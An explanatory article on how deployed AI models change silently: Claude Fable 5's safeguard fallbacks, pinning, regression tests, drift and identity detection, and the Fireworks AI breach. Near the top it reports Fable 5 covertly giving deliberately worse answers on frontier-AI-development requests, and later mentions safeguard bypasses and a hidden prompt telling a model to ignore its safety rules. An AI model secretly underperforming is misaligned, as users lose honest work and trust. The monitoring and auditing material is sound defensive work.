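### Claude Fable 5

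The safeguard layer can greatly change what a pinned model will do, as customers of Claude Fable 5 learned within weeks of its launch on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to selected partners, but has much stronger safeguards. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking or biology, Anthropic's apps openly passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8.

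For requests about frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure to train large AI models, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 would instead give deliberately worse answers without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety tests and safeguards. The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or one request in 3,300. A customer with a typical mix of requests would therefore expect to trigger it an average of 0.3 times in 1,000 test prompts, although a company that writes training software might have triggered it every day.

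Researchers objected within hours, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized by the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weak points. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic now called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for the refusal.

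Anthropic warned that, as a tradeoff, users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A visible refusal still seems clearly better for customers, because they can send the refused request to another model, whereas they may unknowingly build a deliberately weakened answer into their product.

Anthropic suspended claude-fable-5 on June 12 to comply with a government order and restored it under the same name on July 1. The restored model had a new classifier, trained to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get around the safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier stops this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to catch many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A software company that had tested the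 model in June therefore got a stricter product in July. Anthropic announced the change a day ahead, but customers had no separate model name for requesting the June classifier.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company updated the biology classifier on its own platform on August 6, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds to follow. For a time, the same model name therefore came with different safeguards depending on the seller. Anthropic has also changed which model answers flagged requests. Opus 5 now answers those about biology and frontier model development, and Opus 4.8 still answers those about hacking. Similarly, in 2024, CrowdStrike customers who had pinned the version of its security software still received a faulty content update.

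*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows how much the safeguards can affect test scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI measured 93% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. These tests predate the July classifier, so the figures may have changed. Science questions are an extreme case. Across all of Vals AI's tests, the way refusals were handled changed the overall score by only about 0.2 points.

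### What a reply can prove

API customers have to set up the fallback themselves. Without it, the API returns a refusal as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. Software that checks only for error codes would count this as a success, even though the answer may be empty.

With a fallback, the reply includes the name of the model that produced the answer and a record of each attempt. If Fable 5 refused, a marker usually shows where the other model took over. But Anthropic remembers the switch for about an hour and may send later requests in the same conversation directly to the second model, and those replies have no marker. Customers should therefore log the model name on every reply. The default fallback setting works like an alias because it follows Anthropic's current recommendations. Customers can instead list specific fallback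 models, which works more like a pin.

OpenAI has offered a different kind of identifier, the system fingerprint, a short code that it says represents the "backend configuration" the model runs with. The fingerprint is used with a seed, a number that makes the sampling code repeat the same random choices each time. If the seed, settings and fingerprint match, two answers to the same request should be mostly identical, but OpenAI does not guarantee it. Microsoft gives the same warning for models on Azure.

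If two replies have different fingerprints, they came from different configurations, but the customer can't tell from this what differed or whether anything changed over time. In the OpenAI forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer sent four requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and got one fingerprint three times and another once. OpenAI was apparently running both configurations at the same time, so an alarm for every fingerprint change would have been useless to this developer. A fingerprint that has never appeared before is more informative, and a customer that logs every fingerprint can check whether complaints began around the time a new one appeared.

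A matching fingerprint is weak evidence that nothing changed, since OpenAI does not list which parts of the system the fingerprint covers. None of the identifiers described here gives the version of a safety classifier. The provider also supplies all of them, so they help customers find a fault when the provider is honest but would not reveal that it had mislabeled its models.

### The case against staying pinned

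A pin also keeps out improvements to the weights, including safety fixes. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but left it in the API (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some of GPT-4o's remaining users complained about GPT-5.2, which had extra guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage people from forming relationships with the chatbot. A company that runs a companionship app could have stayed on GPT-4o through the API, but it would have missed any of those protections that were in GPT-5.2 itself. A provider can still change safeguards outside the weights, as Anthropic did when it made Fable 5 stricter, and so can protect customers who never update anything.

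An old model can also become expensive or hard to keep. AWS's older policy, in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, keeps models launched before September 7, 2026 available for at least 12 months, but *FoundationModelLifecycle* tells customers to expect higher prices in the last part of a model's life. Under the newer policy, AWS may cut off existing customers who have not used a retiring model for 15 days. A customer that keeps the old model as a fallback could lose access this way, because a fallback may go unused for months.

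The longer a customer stays on an old model, the more its prompts depend on that model's behavior. Many prompts written for older models ask for a section of reasoning before the answer because this often improved results. On newer Claude models, the same instruction can trigger a classifier meant to stop people from copying the model's internal reasoning. For this kind of refusal, Anthropic recommends no fallback and advises changing the prompt. A customer that skipped several versions may face this problem, the missing temperature setting and a new writing style at once, with 60 days to fix them.

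Pinning a model version is probably most useful for choosing when to change models rather than avoiding the change. A customer can start testing the replacement when it comes out, while the old model is still months from retirement.

### Testing a replacement side by side

OpenAI's general advice to customers replacing a model is to run representative requests on both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. If the insurer had pinned GPT-4.1 mini, which retires on January 14, 2027, it would compare that model with GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends.

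The insurer first needs a regression set, a fixed collection of test cases that it can rerun later. It could take 1,000 letters from its logs, with personal details removed, and have staff agree on the right category for each. It should overrepresent rare but important letters, such as legal threats, or there will be too few to judge. The insurer then runs every letter through both models with the same prompt, and runs the old model, GPT-4.1 mini, a second time. If the old model's two runs differ on 12 letters, 12 differences between the models would not be unusual.

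Suppose both models sort 930 letters correctly and both get 20 wrong. Only GPT-6 Luna gets another 35 right, and only GPT-4.1 mini gets the remaining 15 right. Switching to Luna therefore raises accuracy from 94.5% to 96.5%. If the models were equally good, each of the 50 letters that only one model got right would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would happen less than once in 100 tries. So the improvement is probably real. The insurer should still read the 15 letters that only GPT-4.1 mini got right. If ten of them are complaints with a legal deadline, the new model is not ready, even though its overall accuracy is higher.

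Other checks are simpler. The software expects one word, so the insurer counts the replies that contain anything else. It also compares refusals, cost and response times, including the slowest replies. If a model has a fallback, the insurer needs to know which model wrote each answer, or it may attribute one model's answers to another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect, the institute's free testing tool, records this. Inspect's fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API and is ignored on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a customer there would have to set up the retry another way.

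If the new model does badly, the prompt may be the cause. The insurer can rewrite the prompt for GPT-6 Luna, but should then test it on letters not used in the rewrite, because the new prompt may work well only on the letters it was fitted to.

The insurer can then run both models on live letters for a week or two but use only the old model's answers. Live letters may include things that the test set missed, such as hundreds of unusual claims after a flood. The insurer then moves a small share of letters to the new model, and later the rest. Microsoft describes a similar procedure for customers with reserved capacity on Azure: create a second deployment, test it, switch the traffic and delete the old one. It is safer to keep the old deployment until its model retires, so that the insurer can switch back.

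Before the old model is shut down, the insurer should save the model's answers to the whole regression set, since it cannot produce them afterwards. It should also keep the tests outside the provider's own tools, because the provider can retire those too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, where customers could store and run such tests, to shut down on November 30, 2026, six weeks before the GPT-4.1 mini shutdown, and directed customers to a tool called Promptfoo.

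## How can a customer detect a change that nobody announced?

A customer may want to know whether its model is the one the seller named, or whether the model's behavior has changed. To test for change, the customer only needs its own record of earlier answers from the same endpoint (the address and model name it sends requests to). To test identity, it needs a trusted copy for comparison. For an open-weight model, it can run the published weights on its own machine. For a closed model bought through a cloud platform or gateway, it can use the developer's own API as the reference. A customer that buys a closed model directly from the developer has no independent reference, so it can only test for change.

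In every case the customer has to start before anything goes wrong, because nobody can collect last week's answers today.

### How many test cases are enough?

The most direct check is to rerun a regression set and count the passes. This measures performance on the customer's own task and works with any API, but detecting a small decline takes surprisingly many cases.

Suppose the customer knows from many earlier runs that 92% of its cases pass, and it wants to notice a fall to 89%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall (the test's power). The number of cases it needs is

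*n* = [ (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁) ]²

where *p*₀ is the normal pass rate and *p*₁ is the lower one. The constants 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.92 and 0.89, the top line comes to 0.71. Dividing by 0.03 and squaring gives about 560 cases. The customer would expect 515 of them to pass and would raise an alarm at 504 or fewer.

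A fault that affects few requests is much harder to catch. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a fault like that makes every affected answer fail, the pass rate falls only from 92% to about 91.3%, and the customer needs about 8,600 test cases to detect the drop.

Comparing the two runs case by case, as the insurer did with its replacement model, can reduce the number of cases needed. If only 1.2% of cases switch between pass and fail when the model hasn't changed, about 290 cases are enough to detect the three-point fall and about 2,200 to detect the rare fault. This advantage is lost with a less consistent model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites measurements from 2023 in which repeated runs of the same version of a GPT model gave different results 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. At 7%,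 detecting the three-point fall would take nearly 700 cases.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A customer that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day will get a false alarm about every 20 days. The customer can lower the rate to 0.1%, but the test then requires about 1,350 cases instead of 560.

Rare faults are easier to find if they cause something that almost never happens otherwise. Suppose one reply in 1,000 normally breaks the insurer's one-word format, and a fault raises that to nine in 1,000. If the insurer checks 340 replies and raises an alarm when at least two break the format, the test's error rates are about the same as before. Software can check the format without knowing the right answer, so the insurer can run this test on live letters.

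### The 2023 dispute about ChatGPT

A large test set can still mislead if it contains the wrong mixture of cases. This was the main objection to the best-known early study of how models change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. In one task, the models had to reason step by step and say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

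GPT-4's average reply to these questions had shrunk from 638 characters to about four. The June version skipped the reasoning and simply answered. In March, the instruction to reason step by step had raised its accuracy by 24 points, but in June it made almost no difference. GPT-4 also got worse at counting the "happy numbers" in a range, falling from 83.6% to 35.2%. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

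Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed some headlines' conclusion that ChatGPT was getting dumber. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports their finding that all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime. By their account, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the score collapsed although neither version was working out the answer. The decline disappeared when they tried 500 composite numbers.

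*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply published by AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes capability from behavior. A model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, but it may not display them in response to a particular prompt. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that they saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capabilities, but that users now needed slightly different prompts to bring them out.

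The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a later version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. Its results support the critics about June, when GPT-4 labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite, but not about March, since a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored only 50%. The main criticism still seems right, because a model that stops showing its work has changed its behavior but may be able to do the task as well as before.

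The code test, similarly, checked whether the models' code ran but not whether it did what it was supposed to, according to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, a newsletter article on the study. The later version also requires the code to pass unit tests. James Zou, one of the three researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

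The distinction mainly affects how a customer repairs its product. The product breaks either way, but a new prompt may fix it if only the model's behavior has changed.

The study is weak evidence of silent change, because it compared two versions that OpenAI had openly dated March and June. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a closer example. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. In long conversations, the ratio of harmful to helpful behavior had flipped by the second test.

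### Watching a single token

Running a large test set every few hours gets expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day, for $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. Researchers have since found much cheaper ways to test for change by looking only at the first token of a reply.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect changes using the log probabilities that some APIs return with each token. These cover the most likely candidates for that token, usually between 5 and 20, and so give far more information than the token alone. Suppose the top candidate's probability falls from 60% to 55%. A customer who only counted answers would need about 600 of them to notice, but the log probabilities show the shift directly.

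They also fluctuate slightly between identical requests, because of rounding and of whatever other requests the servers are processing, so a simple check for equality would raise constant alarms. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Send a one-letter prompt, "x", ten times and ask for one token of output. Save the log probabilities.
2. Do the same again later.
3. For each candidate token, work out its average log probability in each batch and take the difference, ignoring the sign. The average of these differences is the test score.
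4. Mix the 20 replies together, deal them at random into two groups of ten, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits score as high as the real one, the endpoint has probably changed.

This last step is called a permutation test, and several of the methods below use it too.

The TinyChange benchmark measures how small a change log-probability tracking can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by training the model further on 1 to 512 examples, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. A test's score is the chance that it rates an altered model as more different than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915. A set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, which is not clearly worse given the margins of error. But at the GPT-4.1 prices used in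 the study, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

The researchers then checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A GPT-4o endpoint on Azure had one suspected change, while a dated GPT-4o snapshot at OpenAI showed none over the same months. None of the 37 is confirmed. The inference hosts Lambda and Nebius would not discuss the details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not answer.

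The main limitation is that many endpoints don't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned them. Providers can also withdraw the feature or make it less convenient. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

Border-input tracking (B3IT), described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the reply and control over the temperature. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely output. Near a temperature of zero, most prompts produce the same token every time, and a small change to the model has no visible effect. On a tied prompt, the model picks each of the two tokens about half the time, and even a tiny change can break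 the tie. If two tokens have probabilities of 41% and 40% at a temperature of 1, then at 0.01 they appear about 92% and 8% of the time. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes on an ordinary prompt but grows without limit on nearly every tied one.

The customer finds such prompts mostly by trial and error. It sends random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps any that give more than one answer. It then picks five of these and samples each 50 times to record how often each answer normally appears. Each later check sends the five prompts three times each, 15 requests in all, and compares the answers with that record. If the model hasn't changed, a prompt that splits evenly between two answers will still give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so one unanimous prompt is weak evidence of a change.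 Five such prompts would all be unanimous by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

On a larger version of TinyChange, the method scored 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The researchers found tied prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 inexpensive live endpoints. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI, the host in one of these cases, confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

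Border-input tracking may be hard to use on the newest closed models. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first visible token is not the first one the model produced. Newer Claude models also accept only the default temperature, which removes most of the method's sensitivity.

Both methods work well for changes that affect every request but poorly for intermittent ones. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, ten probes have only an 8% chance of encountering it. A one-letter prompt is also unlikely to trigger a safety classifier, so neither method would have detected the stricter classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. A regression set can detect this kind of change if it includes some borderline cases, such as the insurer's letter about a chemical fire.

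### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

To test identity, the customer collects answers from the endpoint and from its trusted copy, and asks whether both could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt, *q* and *q*′ are two from the endpoint, and E stands for the average over many such pairs. The similarity of two answers, *k*, is the number of positions at which both have the same token or character. Suppose answers from the trusted copy match each other in 20 of 50 positions on average, answers from the endpoint match each other in 22, and answers from different sources match in 15. The discrepancy is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If both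 sources ran the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and the discrepancy would be close to zero. A permutation test shows whether the discrepancy could be due to chance.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with watermarked output. It almost always detected a completely different model, though its power was only about 75% for some pairs of models within Meta's Llama family.

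In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints for Llama models at nine companies, for less than $1 per test. Eleven of the endpoints did not match the weights that Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, and says that no provider knew of the work before publication.

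A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the discrepancy explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints.

The test may also be less reliable than these results suggest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried it on smaller models quantized to 8 bits and found that it detected the quantization less than 20% of the time, usually close to the 5% expected by chance. The paper also found large discrepancies between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host.

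*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer paid requests but more of the customer's own computing. The customer sends 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint once each, and has its trusted copy of the model answer each prompt 100 times. It then scores how surprising each answer is by averaging the logarithm of each token's rank in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens. For each prompt, it notes where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores.

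If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in that order, so the 100 positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are. Too many answers near the surprising end would suggest a different model.

The researchers averaged the test's power over every share of substituted requests, from none to all. For three models quantized to 4 bits, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64, somewhat better than the discrepancy test's. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit quantization. Both were much better at detecting a hidden prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. On live APIs, both tests flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, as behaving differently than on the researchers' own machine. Their results differed for a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face. The discrepancy test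 flagged it every time, but only because the API left out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the test no longer flagged the model.

The rank-based test requires the weights, so it doesn't work for closed models. For those, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's official API as the trusted copy. The method repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colors, because models differ in which options they pick most often. The customer records 1,000 answers to each of five such prompts from the official API, then sends each prompt to the reseller 50 times. A chi-squared test compares the counts for each prompt, and a further formula combines the five results.

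In live tests of 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the check clearly detected nearly every replacement of one model by another. Each check takes 250 requests. For the four models the researchers priced, a check cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the reference recording cost less than $1. A customer could also use the method to detect changes by comparing an endpoint with a recording of the same endpoint from an earlier month. This would suit closed models that offer neither log probabilities nor control over the temperature. But the researchers tested the method on complete replacements, so how well it detects a small update is unknown.

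### Honest providers that fail, and dishonest ones that pass

All the identity tests assume that an honest provider runs the model in the same way as the customer's trusted copy, but many honest providers don't. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the weights of five models the same and added a system prompt, as a provider might do without telling anyone. The prompt was a single blank space, one short sentence, or a paragraph of customer-service instructions, which made 15 combinations of model and prompt. The discrepancy test wrongly reported a different model in 67% of them and the rank-based test in 53%. The blank space alone caused this error in the discrepancy test on three of the five models.

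AgentProv ignores the wording of the answers. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model chooses. It gave a false alarm in one of the 15 combinations and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. A check takes 1,000 requests and costs less than $1. On nine live endpoints, the discrepancy test accepted one, the rank-based test accepted two, and AgentProv accepted seven. Nobody outside the hosts knows which models were running, so these results don't show which test is right.

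These results are not false alarms for a customer that wants to detect any change, because a new hidden system prompt can break a product as easily as new weights can. But this evidence alone is not enough to accuse the provider of swapping the model.

A customer can also find hidden prompts in a simpler way, by comparing token counts. Providers report how many input tokens they processed, and a customer that knows how the model splits text can count its own. If the provider's number is consistently higher, something has added text. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44% did not match the official format.

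Other ordinary settings cause the same problem. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists default temperatures, limits on which tokens the sampling code may choose, and penalties for repetition. The researchers adjusted the discrepancy and rank-based tests to tolerate this variation, then had a cheaper model answer 10% of 200 requests. Neither test ever detected the substitution. The researchers adapted these rival tests themselves, so a better adaptation might have performed better.

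Changing a setting such as temperature shifts all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces a few very odd ones. Their alternative test therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch and then counts the answers that are still surprising. In 13 of 16 trials, it caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16. False alarms stayed below 7% on all 26 ordinary endpoints. Like the rank-based test, it needs the model's weights. On long answers, it almost never detected a substitute that was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform.

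A dishonest provider could easily recognize a test prompt such as the letter "x", send it to the genuine model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts for this reason, though they have not tried their method against a provider that knows how it works. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping some test prompts private and replacing them often. A provider can also make the substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. In one trial, AgentProv detected GPT-4o mini answering under the name GPT-4o when the smaller model handled 60% of the requests, but not when it handled half.

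A regression test is probably hardest for the provider to recognize if it uses real letters and is sent with the usual system prompt at the usual times of day. Stronger proof of which model ran would require the provider's cooperation, for example through hardware attestation.

### A schedule that a mid-sized customer could afford

Suppose the insurer now sorts 2,000 letters a day with GPT-6 Luna. Miao and colleagues list its price in September 2026 as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's as $2 and $10. If each letter and its instructions come to about 1,000 tokens and the answer to about five, the insurer could afford all of this:

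| How often | Check | Extra requests each time | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply | Log the model name, fingerprint, token counts and stop reason; count format errors and refusals | None | Storage only |
| Every hour | Log probabilities of one token, or five border inputs, if the API allows either | 10 to 15 | $0.14 to $2.20 at GPT-4.1 prices |
| Every week | Regression set of 1,000 letters | 1,000 | About $5 on GPT-6 Luna, $107 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
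| Every week, if the hourly check is impossible | Five multiple-choice prompts, compared with an earlier recording | 250 | Up to about $2.50, plus $1 for the recording |
| Every month, if a reseller or inference host supplies the model | Identity test against the official API or the published weights | 100 to 1,000 | Probably under $15, plus computing for a local copy |

Reasoning would raise these costs, because providers bill it as output. With 500 tokens of reasoning per letter, the weekly regression set would cost about $18 a year on GPT-6 Luna and $370 on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Labor costs more than any of this. If staff take two minutes to agree on the right category for each letter, labeling 1,000 letters takes about 33 hours. Staff will also have to replace some of the letters as the insurer's mail changes.

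If GPT-6 Luna normally sorts 96.5% of the set correctly, the weekly run would probably catch a fall to about 95%. The insurer has to rely on live letters to detect rare faults. A fault that breaks the format of eight more replies in 1,000 would raise the daily count of malformed replies from about 2 to about 18, which is too large a rise to attribute to chance.

The hourly check will produce some false alarms, so the insurer should wait until several checks in a row detect a change. These checks can't show whether the change affects the letters, so the insurer should then run the regression set immediately instead of waiting for its weekly date. If the letters are unaffected, the insurer can accept the change and record a new baseline, since the old one would keep setting off the alarm.

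## What happens when a supplier in the chain is broken into?

An intruder who breaks into a supplier can do serious harm without changing any of the model's answers. If somebody copied policyholders' letters from the insurer's inference host, the model would score as well as ever on the weekly regression set, and the hourly probes would detect nothing. The insurer would probably have to wait for the host to notice the theft and report it.

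Hackers broke into Fireworks AI, an inference host for open-weight models, in October 2026. The company has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Criminals attacked several AI development platforms that month, according to *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (KIberblick, 2026), a German report citing the security company Wiz. Three Fireworks customers (Notion, Uber and Cursor) have since traced losses of their own to the company.

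### Two intrusions at Fireworks

On October 6, Fireworks found that somebody was using its internal credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that a computer accepts as proof of identity) without permission. The company published its first bulletin on October 9, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's analysis, summarizes the bulletin. The intruder had reached settings that a limited number of customers used for evaluation jobs, where they had stored API keys and tokens so the jobs could connect to other services. Fireworks had no evidence at the time that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic (the requests and answers passing through its servers).

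The second intrusion came through one of Fireworks' own suppliers, a cloud company that hosted its research machines. That company had a security incident on October 23. A day later, the intruder went through it to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there that exposed more customer data. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected this the same day, and that from October 25 it saw no further successful intrusion into the systems its customers use.

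Fireworks published a longer account on November 9, after hiring investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The intruder had reached account details, invoices, balances and usage records. For a limited set of accounts, the losses also included stored keys and tokens, parts of datasets, and incomplete model weights. The intruder could not have taken payment card numbers, because Fireworks does not store them. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that the company also found no impact on its main inference product, Training SDK or Nexus. These three products keep no customer data by default, according to 杨, and Fireworks saw no sign that prompts or answers had leaked from them.

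A customer that relied on the October bulletin might have replaced its keys and left its datasets where they were. The bulletin may have been accurate when Fireworks wrote it, since the intruder may have taken the datasets only later. KIberblick attributes the loss of the datasets to the second intrusion, while David leaves open which intrusion was responsible. Even so, "no evidence" was a weak assurance from a company three days into its investigation, and customers had no access to the logs that could have confirmed it. By mid-November, Fireworks had still not explained how the intruder got the company's internal credentials.

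Fireworks blames a criminal group that steals access to AI models and resells it, a practice called LLMjacking. The victim gets the bill for the buyers' use. Greig reported that Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, has seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organizations before they stopped the theft. Reselling access explains the theft of API keys much better than the theft of driver's licenses at Uber. More than one group may have been involved, and David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

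### Notion's week

Notion makes software for shared notes and documents, with a built-in AI assistant. Notion (2026) said in a security advisory that it used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product. It also used Fireworks' models to classify users' conversations with the assistant for Insights, a feature that shows organizations how they use AI. This classification is much like the insurer's letter sorting.

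On the evening of November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of Notion's data. Notion investigated and found only artificial test data, but still disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning. On November 4, it deleted everything it had stored there. On November 6, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have reached customer data, and on November 8 it confirmed the final dataset. Notion contacted the affected customers the next day, a week after the first warning.

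Notion was right to act before it was certain. If it had assumed the first message was complete, its systems would have stayed connected to a compromised supplier for at least three more days. But neither disconnecting nor deleting data could recover what the intruders had already copied. Deleting data can also make it harder for the customer to work out what it has lost. Notion identified its affected customers from a dataset that Fireworks supplied four days after the deletion. If Fireworks had been unable to supply one, Notion would have been worse off unless it had kept its own copy or list.

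The dataset contained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces (the separate areas where customers keep their documents). For the vast majority of those workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who had written them or where. Unlabeled transcripts are harder to exploit, but they may still contain names, client details or passwords that people typed into the chat. Notion advised affected customers to treat the transcripts as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into the assistant.

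Notion had not expected Fireworks to have kept the transcripts. Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep none of Notion's data, KIberblick reported, but Notion wrote on a help page that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Notion's account is hard to reconcile with Fireworks' statement that its inference product keeps nothing by default and that no inference traffic leaked. Perhaps Notion's classification jobs ran through another part of the service, where the default did not apply. Both statements could then be true even though Notion users' chats leaked. A customer that relies on a no-retention promise should therefore ask which products and endpoints it covers, and whether it includes logs and files uploaded for batch jobs. The customer still has to trust the answer, because it cannot search the host's disks.

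### Uber's storage

Uber had built a cloud storage environment for Fireworks to use, according to David. On October 7, someone used Fireworks' credentials to read its contents. According to the notice Uber filed with Iowa's attorney general, the intruder took images of driver's licenses along with names, addresses, dates of birth and license numbers (Lilly, 2026, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*). Uber put the total at 149,346 people. Earlier news stories gave a figure of about 7,870, which covered only three states.

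Uber had set up alerts for unauthorized access to this environment. In a notice quoted by TechCrunch and then by Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026), Uber said "no alerts were triggered" because the hackers used Fireworks' own credentials. The intrusion looked like an approved supplier reading files it was allowed to read. To detect it, Uber would have needed an alert for unusual behavior by an approved account, such as reading thousands of files in an hour or connecting from an unfamiliar address. Uber could also have accepted the credentials only from Fireworks' own network, although that would not stop an intruder already working from one of the supplier's machines.

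Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on October 6, the intruder read Uber's data on October 7, and Fireworks told Uber on October 9. If Fireworks had spent October 6 warning every customer whose systems it could enter, Uber might have closed the storage in time. But Fireworks may not have known that day which credentials the intruder had, and a supplier with 10,000 customers will hesitate to alarm them all.

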